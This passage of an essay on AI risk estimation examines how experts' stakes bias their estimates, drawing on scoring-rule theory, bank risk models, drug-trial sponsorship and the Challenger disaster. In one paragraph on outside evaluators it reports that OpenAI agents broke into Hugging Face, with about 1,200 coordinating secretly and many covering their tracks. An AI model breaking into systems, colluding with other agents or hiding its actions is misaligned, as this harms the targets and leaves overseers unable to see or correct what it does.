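Professors with secure jobs still have reputations to protect. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared fear of killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Anyone with a remark like that on record may find it awkward to enter 0.1 at a severity node, and people who have predicted catastrophe for years would find a low number just as awkward. Some academics think that talk of extinction distracts from harms already happening. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam called the survey's vague scenarios a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. A concern like his could lower estimates of extinction and raise estimates for discrimination or loss of privacy.

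Events will rarely show which expert was right. Suppose one expert gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives zero. If someone initially finds them equally credible and ten years pass without a disaster, that person should still think there is about a 47 percent chance that the first expert was right (0.9 / (0.9 + 1)). Reputations in this debate therefore depend little on accuracy, and audiences notice consistency more easily. Some people still change their minds publicly. In 2023 Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023).

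These groups overlap. Dawn Song, who signed the July letter as a vice president at Meta, is also a professor at Berkeley, so an organiser who recruited her as an academic would be recruiting an executive at an AI developer too.

### Outside evaluators and government officials

Outside evaluators test models for developers or investigate what went wrong with them. Many need a developer's permission to access an unreleased model, and some depend on its fees. They could lose both by writing a harsh report, which gives them a reason to estimate low values at the safeguards and success nodes for that developer's models. Evaluators also need customers and governments to believe that AI requires testing, which favours high estimates for the industry in general. They also have a stake in their reputation, which one missed failure could ruin. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside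 the company, which would give them better information but also more to lose if they fell out with it.

Evaluators who depend on AI companies sometimes still report damaging findings. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reported that about 1,200 agents had coordinated secretly and that many had tried to cover their tracks. However, the attack was already public. An evaluator who finds a weakness that nobody else knows about is under more pressure to soften the findings.

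Government officials can be blamed both for failing to prevent a disaster and for rules that hold back an industry. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that American companies must race ahead or lose to China. Officials who share that aim would have a reason to prefer low estimates at any node where a high estimate could justify a delay. Security agencies might prefer high estimates at the attempts node, since a larger threat supports a larger budget. Governments also buy AI systems, as in the contract that led Turner to resign, and a buyer may prefer to hear that the product is safe.

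### How selection separates the groups

Carl is an example of selection, because he already believed his low estimate before he joined the developer. Selection can make the average estimates of whole groups differ even if nobody distorts their own. Suppose that half of 1,000 AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent and half put it at 1 percent. If a fifth of the worried half and one in fifty of the others go into safety work, the safety group has 100 worried members and 10 unworried ones, and its average estimate is 9.2 percent. The average among the 890 who stay in other work is 5.0 percent.

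People's views on AI risk can affect where they work, sometimes in unexpected ways. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed they had to build the technology because nobody else would act responsibly. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* quotes his post at length in Turkish. If his impression is right, Anthropic attracts people because they are worried about AI, and working for an AI developer would be a poor predictor of a person's risk estimate. Generalist forecasters may not be a neutral comparison either, since those who become convinced that the danger is great may leave forecasting for safety work.

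Resignations change the averages too. If 100 of the 400 worried researchers outside safety work quit the industry in protest, the average estimate among those who remain falls from 5.0 to 4.4 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

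## How far can a stake move a model's result?

Selection, shading and wishful thinking can each leave a panel's estimates a little too low or too high. The error in a single parameter may be too small to notice, but a risk model multiplies its parameters, so the errors multiply too.

### Small errors at every node

The invented example has 20 attempts a year and parameters of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.03 harmful events a year. Suppose an expert lowers all four numbers by 30 percent, to 14, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.035. Each is still a believable estimate, but the result falls to 0.0072. Raising all four by 30 percent gives 0.086, about twelve times the lowered figure.

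| Change at every node | Events a year | Release under the 0.02 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent lower | 0.0072 | Allowed |
| 10 percent lower | 0.0197 | Allowed |
| None | 0.03 | Refused |
| 10 percent higher | 0.044 | Refused |
| 30 percent higher | 0.086 | Refused |

An expert who wants the release therefore needs to lower each number by only 10 percent, and hardly anyone could say with confidence that the safeguards node is 0.3 rather than 0.27. If the model had ten nodes and the same result, lowering each by 4 percent would be enough.

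Errors in different directions partly cancel. If two of the four numbers are 30 percent too low and the other two 30 percent too high, the result is 0.025, not far from the original. Errors are less likely to cancel when the same people estimate every node. Murray and colleagues keep one group of experts for a whole risk model because estimating some parameters helps with the others. The reason is sensible, but using one group also means that one person's stake can affect the entire chain.

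Analysts in other fields call the upward version of this problem *compounded conservatism*. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, pointed out that when a model multiplies several independent inputs, each set cautiously high, the result is more extreme than any of them. Suppose the four parameters are equally uncertain and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who enters the 95th percentile of each gets roughly the 99.95th percentile of the risk, which the true risk would exceed about one time in 2,000. The Nuclear Institute, in *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, warns that cautious inputs can easily produce a "ridiculously unrealistic" output without the analyst knowing. It asks for caution in the analysis as a whole, not in every element.

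### Why a larger panel does not remove a shared bias

Averaging experts' estimates reduces errors that differ from expert to expert, but not a bias they all share. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, each estimate equals the true value plus a shared bias *b* and an independent personal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The mean squared error of the average of *n* estimates is then b² + σ²/n.

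If b = 0.3, estimates are about 35 percent too high (b = −0.3 would make them 26 percent too low). With σ = 0.5, one expert has a mean squared error of 0.34. Ten experts reduce it to 0.09 + 0.025 = 0.115, and a hundred to 0.0925. The error stays above 0.09 however many experts are on the panel.

Three unbiased experts with the same scatter would have a mean squared error of 0.083, lower than that of a biased panel of any size. A single unbiased expert would have an error of 0.25, higher than that of the biased panel of ten. Dropping conflicted experts therefore improves accuracy only if enough others remain.

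Shared bias matters more when a model chains several nodes together. A bias of 0.3 at each of four nodes adds up to 1.2, which contributes 1.44 to the squared error of the result. If the experts' personal errors are independent from node to node, the scatter among ten experts adds only 0.1. Bias therefore makes up 94 percent of the squared error, compared with 78 percent at one node. If every expert leaned low by 0.3 at every node, the model would give about 0.009 instead of the true 0.03, however many experts were on the panel.

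Simulation does not help either. Murray and colleagues draw values at random from each expert's ranges, then combine the results across experts. The spread of the combined results reflects how unsure the experts are, but if they all centred their ranges too low, those results will be too low as well.

Jackson and colleagues caution that estimates from language models reflect the data and refinement used in training, and are not free from bias or manipulation. Copies of one model would probably share most of their errors. In the SaferAI cyber study, the simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than the human panel and expressed less uncertainty, particularly for more capable AI systems. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but the simulated experts' narrower ranges are no reason to prefer their estimates.

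### One extreme answer

A single expert with a stake can move a model's result a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the organiser combines the answers. Suppose nine experts put the success node at 0.1 and a tenth answers 0.9. The mean rises to 0.18, which would raise the model's result from 0.03 to 0.054, while the median stays at 0.1. If the tenth expert answered zero instead, the mean would fall only to 0.09, so one person can raise the mean of small probabilities much further than she can lower it.

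Some analysts use the geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, because it suits numbers that range over several powers of ten. But one expert can manipulate it by giving a very low estimate. If the tenth expert answers 0.0001, the geometric mean drops from 0.1 to 0.05 and the model's result drops to 0.015, low enough for the release to be approved. A median protects against this too, but not against a bias that most of the panel shares.

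### Paying experts for accuracy

Another approach is to penalize distorted answers. A *scoring rule* is a formula that rewards forecasters according to the probability they reported and what then happened. Many obvious formulas reward exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose score equals the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. If she believes there is a 70 percent chance of sun, 20 percent of cloud and 10 percent of rain, she averages 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 by reporting honestly and 0.7 by claiming to be certain of sun.

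A scoring rule is *proper* if experts maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. The best-known one is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score. The expert receives −λ(x − r)², where r is the reported probability, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and λ is the amount of money at risk. (The organiser can add a fixed fee so that the expert doesn't lose overall.) If the expert believes the probability is q, the expected payment is −λ[(r − q)² + q(1 − q)]. Her report affects only the (r − q)² term, so she maximises her expected payment by reporting r = q.

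Now give the expert a stake. Suppose she loses k dollars for each unit of probability she reports, because a higher figure hurts her employer. She then maximises −λ(r − q)² − kr. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2λ(r − q) − k = 0, so her best report is

r = q − k/(2λ).

At the low rates in the example, 0.03 events a year is nearly the same as a 3 percent chance of an event in a year, so we can set q = 0.03. With λ = $1,000 and k = $40, she reports 0.01, two thirds below her true estimate. The lower report gains her 40 × 0.02 = $0.80 outside the scoring rule and costs her 1,000 × 0.02² = $0.40 in expected score.

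This happens because the quadratic rule is almost flat near the honest answer, so small distortions barely lower the expert's score. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, derive a general version of this result. For a small stake, the distortion grows in proportion to the stake and shrinks as the score becomes more sharply curved, while the expert's loss of score grows with the square of the stake. Under the quadratic rule, the shift is the same whatever the expert believes, so an organiser who knew k could add 0.02 back, but organisers seldom know k.

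The *logarithmic rule*, which pays λ ln r if the event happens and λ ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, penalizes misreported small probabilities much more heavily. The expected penalty for reporting 0.01 instead of 0.03 is λ[0.03 ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99)], or about 0.013λ, against 0.0004λ under the quadratic rule. With λ = $1,000, that is $13 instead of 40 cents, and the same expert would report 0.029. Part of the difference arises because the logarithmic rule puts more money at risk. If the event happens after she reports 0.01, she loses 4.6λ, compared with 0.98λ under the quadratic rule, and if she had reported zero, her loss under the logarithmic rule would be infinite.

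Real stakes are far larger than $40. For the employee with $2 million in shares, the release was worth $70,000 after allowing for a possible disaster. If her report alone decided the release, she would need to move it from 0.03 to just under 0.02. Making that unprofitable would require a λ of about $700 million under the quadratic rule and $32 million under the logarithmic one. No organiser could offer such terms, and no employee could pay the penalty if the event happened.

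Scoring also directly affects only what experts report. Ana, who believes the probability at the safeguards node is 0.3 but reports 0.15, would have a reason to change her answer. Ben and Carl believe it is 0.15, so under a proper rule they would expect the highest payment for reporting 0.15. The prospect of payment might still make Ben look harder at the tests he discounted.

An expert with no outside stake may still not report honestly if she dislikes risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that the quadratic rule is not proper for such people, because the honest report can carry more risk than another one. A report of 0.5 earns the same score whatever happens, so risk aversion moves reports towards 0.5 and makes rare events look more likely. In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) combined theory with an experiment on forecasters who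 had a financial stake in the event or could hedge their predictions, and found "complex distortions" in their reports. For example, a shareholder who would lose heavily in a disaster could report too high a probability as insurance, because she would then get a better score if the disaster happened.

### When the stake is in the decision

A release decision usually has a threshold, so an expert gains nothing from reporting a lower number unless it changes the outcome. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses this case using a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the hall. The forecaster is most tempted to misreport when their honest belief is close to the point where the decision changes. In the AI example, with λ = $1,000, an expert who lowers an estimate from 0.03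 to just under the limit of 0.02 loses 10 cents under the quadratic rule, while one who lowers it from 0.1 loses $6.40.

Boutilier's solution is to subtract from the expert's score whatever the decision is worth to her, so that her total payoff depends only on accuracy. But the organiser has to know that value, and may have to pay her a lot to take part. If he knows it only to within a range of $10,000, she could still gain up to $20,000 by misreporting. Keeping the threshold secret reduces the temptation but does not remove it, because she can guess where it is.

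Lovén and Tarkoma suggest a stricter bar instead, and mention that regulators who approve self-reported risk assessments could use one. Suppose approval is worth 10 cents to the expert and λ is $1,000. If the regulator accepts only reports of 0.01 or lower, someone who believes 0.02 would lose exactly 10 cents by reporting 0.01. Experts who believe the risk is below 0.02 will therefore report 0.01 or lower, and those who believe it is higher will not, so the regulator makes the same decisions as it would with honest reports and a bar of 0.02. But everyone who believes a figure between 0.01 and 0.02 now reports 0.01, so an analyst can't recover their actual beliefs for a risk model. The method also fails if approval is worth more than 40 cents, because some experts who believe the risk is above 0.02 would then gain even by reporting zero.

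### Events that may never settle the score

Scoring an estimate requires an outcome, and for catastrophic risks the outcome may come too late or never. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to pay or be paid. Even over a hundred years, if the true risk is 0.03 a year, there is about a one in five chance of at most one event, which is what people would expect from an estimate of 0.01. In every year without an event, an expert who reported 0.01 earns more than one who honestly reported 0.03.

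Some nodes have no outcome even in principle. For example, a question about severity given a successful attack never resolves if no attack succeeds. A forecast can also change the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this cannot happen. Suppose an expert who cares only about her score reports 0.03, and the regulator blocks the release. Because the event can no longer occur, she loses 90 cents under the quadratic rule with λ = $1,000. If she had reported 0.02, the regulator would still have blocked the release and she would have lost only 40 cents, so accuracy pay alone gives her a reason to lower her estimate.

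Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They recommend adding *reciprocal scoring*, which pays members of one panel for predicting another panel's answers.

### Paying for predictions of another panel

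*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the event they are forecasting. The organiser splits forecasters with good records into separate teams and pays each person more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. If the members of the other team are trying to find the truth, a forecaster's best guess at their answer is his or her own best estimate of the truth.

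One experiment tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve, such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases a few weeks ahead. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In the first, the most accurate forecasters by Brier score won $100. In the second, which used reciprocal scoring, the prizes went to those closest to a panel of proven forecasters, and in the control group the winners were drawn at random. The median person beat the control group's average error by 0.53 standard deviations with Brier scoring, 0.52 with reciprocal scoring and 0.34 in the control group. Brier scoring was slightly ahead on a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates. The organisers of a later tournament on existential risks adopted reciprocal scoring, but the participants in this experiment had no evident stake in questions such as the weather. The results therefore support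 reciprocal scoring as a way to get people to make an effort, but are only weak evidence on whether it restrains people with a stake.

Karger and colleagues' model gives some reason for doubt because it assumes that each forecaster's information is unbiased, which rules out a common bias from the start. In the model, a forecaster who reports r loses α(r − q)² because they care about the truth and π(r − m)² because of the prize, where m is the other panel's typical answer. If everyone has read the same misleading briefing, each panel earns its prize by predicting the other's mistake.

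Suppose α and π are both $1,000 and only one expert has the earlier stake of k per unit of reported probability. If everyone else reports 0.03, her best report is q − k/(2(α + π)) = 0.02, which is closer to her belief than the 0.01 she would report without the prize. But if both panels share the stake and know it, each member expects the others to report low and does the same. The prize then cancels out of the equation, so only the members' own concern for the truth limits the distortion, and everyone reports q − k/(2α) = 0.01 however large the prize is.

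Karger and colleagues write that the method is not "knave-proof". Friends on opposite teams could coordinate their answers, and forecasters who think the others are biased have a reason to copy the bias. Someone with private information has a reason to ignore it if the other team is unlikely to find it. They propose large teams that share what they know. If each member has a 10 percent chance of coming across a fact, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5 percent of the time. That works for an obscure article, but not for a developer's confidential test results. An employee who has seen attackers get past the safeguards in 30 percent of unpublished tests would earn more by reporting the figure outsiders are likely to infer from published tests.

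## Do interests measurably shift expert estimates in other fields?

These calculations used invented payoffs, so they show how a stake could move an estimate but not how far stakes move estimates in practice. Researchers in law, medicine, toxicology and banking have tried to measure the effect. Their main difficulty is that people with a stake often also know more, like an employee who has run unpublished tests, or already held their view before they took the job, as Carl did.

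### Stakes handed out at random

Experimenters can rule out both explanations by assigning stakes at random. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, did this with 98 MBA students, who played the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same 27 pages of case material, then guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. A close guess earned them money or points towards their grade. The students then had half an hour to settle, and each lost an imaginary $5,000 for every five minutes without a deal.

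In the 26 pairs of students who received no further instructions, plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award were on average $21,783 higher than defendants', a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560. In earlier experiments with randomly assigned roles, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'. The students had no obvious reason to shade their guesses, because at that stage they were paid only for accuracy, and they seem to have believed their own figures.

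The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, and their average gap was $4,676. With so few pairs, that result is consistent with no gap and with one of about $16,000. Babcock and colleagues had earlier tried telling people about the bias, but it made no difference. People expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, which agrees with Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. The bias may extend beyond students. Babcock and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that experienced trial lawyers and teachers' contract negotiators share it. Stark and Milyavsky, who later gave 468 law students from twelve US law schools similar roles, also describe lawyers as prone to it when representing a client. But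 a lawyer's job is to argue for one side, whereas an employee on an expert panel is supposed to give her own view, even if she feels loyal to her company.

Simply wanting something to happen has a weaker effect. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was and recorded what people expected. The clearest effects came from a card game in which players knew the make-up of a deck and guessed whether they would draw a marked card. They said yes more often if the marked card won them money. The evidence was weak outside games of chance.

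Even the card game results may have little bearing on risk models. A player who thinks the odds are about even can guess "yes" because she wants to win, without believing the card is any more likely, whereas an expert estimating a node has to give a probability. The lawsuit is probably a closer comparison, because a file of mixed evidence, like mixed test results, gives people plenty to select from.

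### Surveys by employer

These experiments mostly used students. Surveys reach working experts, whose stakes are real, but they cannot assign those stakes at random.

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology and found that those who worked in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those at universities did. In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about risks including nuclear waste. Scientists at universities or in state and local government saw greater danger than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or for private research laboratories.

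Life scientists were more worried about nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the differences between employers remained when Barke and Jenkins-Smith controlled for field. Scientists in the same field may still differ in what they know and in why they chose their employer. An industrial toxicologist may have seen how carefully factories handle a chemical, or may have gone into industry because she never thought chemicals were very dangerous. Her survey answer can't show which of these is true, or whether her salary has changed her mind.

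### Who pays for the study

Medicine has a large body of evidence on the effects of interests, though it concerns study results rather than experts' probability estimates. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37).

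Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers rated the evidence moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship mattered.

Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of the standard checks for bias and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment), so sloppy methods do not explain their more favourable results. Companies may influence the results before a trial begins, by choosing what to test and what to compare it with. They may also pay for a trial only when they have good reason to expect success, in which case the results could be both favourable and correct.

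*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. In an example given by ScienceBlog, Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three with other funding. Those 17 trials prove little by themselves, because chance would produce a split at least as favourable to Wyeth's trials about one time in eight, so the evidence comes from the whole set of drug pairs.

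Trial length, dosage and patient characteristics did not explain the effect. Publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to stay unpublished, was an important factor, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help. Publication bias could affect an AI risk model even if every expert on the panel were independent and honest. If developers publish mainly the tests that their safeguards passed, all the experts will read the same one-sided evidence and share its bias.

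The newer evidence mostly points the same way. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared trials that industry funded alone with trials that it co-funded. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 percent of the industry-only trials and 80 percent of the co-funded ones. Because companies helped fund both groups, this comparison probably understates any effect of sponsorship.

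But sponsored studies sometimes produce smaller estimates than independent ones. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs and found a greater benefit in the independent studies. The sponsored studies still drew favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases compared with 21 of 28 for the independent studies. One possible reason for the smaller estimates is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs an accurate estimate, while an academic gains more from a striking result. An AI developer might likewise estimate a risk more accurately for its own use than for a regulator.

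### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks are the closest parallel to an AI developer that reports its own risk. They must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or *capital*, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the international agreement Basel II, which Germany implemented in 2007, a bank can use its own risk models with its supervisor's approval. The bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns that probability into a capital requirement. Lower estimates reduce the requirement, which banks generally want. Unlike catastrophes, defaults are common enough for researchers to check the estimates.

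Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks, out of 1,603, that chose this approach. Supervisors approved the banks' models for one group of loans at a time, so between 2008 and 2012 the same bank had some loans whose estimates determined its capital requirement (*counted* loans) and others whose estimates did not (*uncounted* loans). Banks reported a default probability for both.

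Many firms have a counted loan from one bank and an uncounted loan from another. Both banks are then estimating the probability of the same default, because contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all. Behn and colleagues compared the two estimates for the same firm in the same year and found that those for counted loans were 22 to 29 percent lower. The gap remained when they allowed for differences between banks in each year, so it did not arise simply because some banks were more optimistic than others.

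In the invented example, cutting the estimate at the safeguards node by 29 percent would lower the result from 0.03 to 0.021 events a year, just above the regulator's limit. Cutting the estimates at both the safeguards and success nodes by only 22 percent would lower it to 0.018, and the developer could release its model.

Actual defaults show which of the banks' differing estimates were wrong. Estimates for counted loans were too low in all five years. Estimates for uncounted loans closely matched the share of borrowers that defaulted in 2008 and were slightly too high in later years. On average, the banks put the default probability at 1.8 percent for counted loans and 2.6 percent for uncounted ones, although counted loans defaulted somewhat more often.

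Behn and colleagues also split the counted loans into four equal groups by reported probability. They then calculated how much capital the formula would have required for loans without collateral if banks had entered the actual default rates.

| Reported default probability | Actual rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100, reported rate | Capital per €100, actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
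| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

With the actual rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76 percent more. Most of the shortfall came from the loans that the banks rated safest. The formula is steepest for those loans, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital.

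Sorting the loans by the reported figure probably exaggerates the multiple in the first row. Even an unbiased bank makes mistakes, and the borrowers it rates too favourably end up in the group with the lowest estimates. But unbiased mistakes should also have made the estimates in the last group too high, and they were too low as well.

### Could the banks have had good reasons?

The financial crisis began during the study, but if the banks had failed to foresee a recession, their estimates for uncounted loans should have been too low as well. The difference between the two kinds of loan also persisted when the economy recovered.

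A second possibility is that banks moved particular loans to the new system first. They needed good data and a working model to win approval, and the models for counted loans were better at predicting which borrowers would default, which should have made the estimates more accurate. Behn and colleagues also looked at counted loans alone, where the order of approval no longer matters. For the same firm in the same year, banks with more to gain from a low estimate, because they had less capital to spare or depended more on interest income, reported lower probabilities of default.

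The banks charged an average interest rate of 8.8 percent on counted loans and 7.9 percent on uncounted ones, and counted loans had higher rates even for the same firm in the same year. If the banks had favourable private information about these borrowers, one would expect them to charge less. Behn and colleagues infer that the banks knew the loans were risky. However, the credit register did not record interest rates, so the researchers had to calculate them from repayments for a small part of the sample.

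Selection is harder to dismiss. A firm seeking a loan may end up borrowing from the bank whose model gives it the lowest risk estimate. The estimates for new loans will then be too low on average, even if every bank's model is right on average across all firms. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, though they think the interest rates suggest that banks also knew their estimates were too low. An AI developer that releases only models whose estimated risk is below a limit has the same problem. Some models will pass because their risk was underestimated, and a safe model whose risk was overestimated will not be released.

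The timing of the errors suggests that banks did not simply rewrite their figures. The estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new system. The understatement was larger for loans issued in the year after the reform than in the year before, by 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about one point in 2010. Staff may have left unfavourable impressions of a new borrower, such as doubts about its managers, out of the model. An employee could do that deliberately, like Ana, or without noticing, like Ben. Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud.

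Supervisors had approved all these models. They examined each model separately, so they had few defaults to judge it by, and they did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, since banks would have adapted to those too.

### Fifteen banks and the same loans

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested the same incentive in the United States. Their data covered 15 banks and 14,870 syndicated loans (loans that several banks make jointly to one borrower) between 2010 and 2013. For each loan and quarter, they compared each bank's estimate of the probability of default with the median estimate. One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median, while another's were 69 percent above it.

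Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point by which their main capital ratio was lower. Across whole loan portfolios, estimates from banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, compared with a median estimate of 0.7 percent in the sample.

Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time, because banks with little capital might just be more relaxed about risk. They found that when a bank's capital fell, its risk estimates fell relative to other banks' estimates. The effect was stronger for large loans and for privately held companies, where outsiders have less information to check an estimate against. Low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates they charged, as if the banks had set prices using information they left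 out of their reports.

Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with defaults, so the low-capital banks might have been accurate and the others too cautious. But the estimates varied with each bank's own capital, which suggests that something other than the borrower was affecting them.

The two banking studies seem to conflict on one point. Behn and colleagues found the greatest understatement among the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that capital mattered more for the riskiest. Both explain their result by the shape of the capital formula. A small cut in a low estimate saves a lot of capital, and a risky loan needs a larger cut to save the same amount. Because this explanation fits both patterns, each pattern is weaker evidence for it. Part of the difference may come from how the studies measured understatement. Behn and colleagues mainly compared banks in proportional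 terms, while Plosser and Santos used percentage points. A 20 percent cut takes 0.02 points off an estimate of 0.1 percent but a full point off an estimate of 5 percent.

Behn and colleagues cite three papers that found signs of underreporting in other settings, and regard them as confirming their own results. One of them, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, studied banks' trading rather than their lending, and counted how often losses exceeded the limits the banks' own models had predicted.

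### Ranking the designs

The table ranks the designs by how well they separate the effect of a stake from differences in knowledge and from selection.

| Design | Separates the stake from knowledge? | Separates the stake from selection? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random roles in a lawsuit | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Counted and uncounted loans to the same firm, checked against defaults | Mostly | Partly |
| 3. Banks' estimates for the same shared loan | Partly | Partly |
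| 4. The same pair of drugs under different sponsors | Partly | Partly |
| 5. All sponsored studies against all others | No | No |
| 6. Surveys by employer | No | No |

The lawsuit experiments are the best evidence that having a stake can shift a person's estimates, because Babcock and colleagues gave both sides the same information and assigned their roles. They are a poor guide to the size of the shift among experts, because a student who has played a defendant for half an hour is in a very different position from an engineer who has worked for an AI developer for five years.

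The best guide to the size of the shift is the 22 to 29 percent figure from the German banks. It comes from professionals with real money at stake who were estimating the probability of one specific event. It also measures what organisations report, so it is more relevant to a developer's published figures than to one employee's answer on a panel. Banks had to compare their models with actual defaults every year, and their estimates were still too low. Nobody can make that comparison at the severity node of an AI risk model, so the error there could be larger. It could also be smaller, because a bank gains from every reduction in its estimates, whereas a developer under a fixed limit does not.

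The comparison of shared loans ranks lower because it has no check against defaults. The drug trials also rank lower, because unpublished results may be missing. Surveys by employer rank last, even though they are the easiest to repeat with AI experts. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI researchers, the safety group's average estimate differed from everyone else's only because of selection, but a survey could not have shown that stakes played no part.

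## When have institutions with a stake misjudged a catastrophic risk?

Researchers could measure how far the German banks understated their risk because borrowers default every year. Disasters are too rare to calculate an average error this way. But after a disaster, investigators can often demand internal documents and question staff, and so learn what people believed beforehand.

### Space Shuttle Challenger

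On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it he compared NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

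The managers could have consulted the flight record of solid-fuel rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. A shuttle used two such rockets, which doubles the risk. In a 1985 document, NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets had carried no crew, and that with people aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials had written the document for a safety analysis of flights carrying plutonium power supplies, and a high failure estimate could have put those flights in doubt.

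Feynman also asked about the three main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

| Who estimated | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The space shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with three of those failures in the second half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that is a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting known faults that engineers had not fixed.

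The estimates in the table fall roughly in the order you would expect from the estimators' stakes, with the outsider's highest and the managers' lowest. Differences in knowledge could explain some of this, because the managers were further from the hardware. But the managers' figure was more than 300 times lower than that of the Marshall engineers who reported to them.

Feynman offered two explanations and did not choose between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government that the shuttle was safe to keep the program funded, or they may have sincerely believed their figure, in which case they had barely communicated with their own engineers. They would be like Ana in the first case and like Ben in the second.

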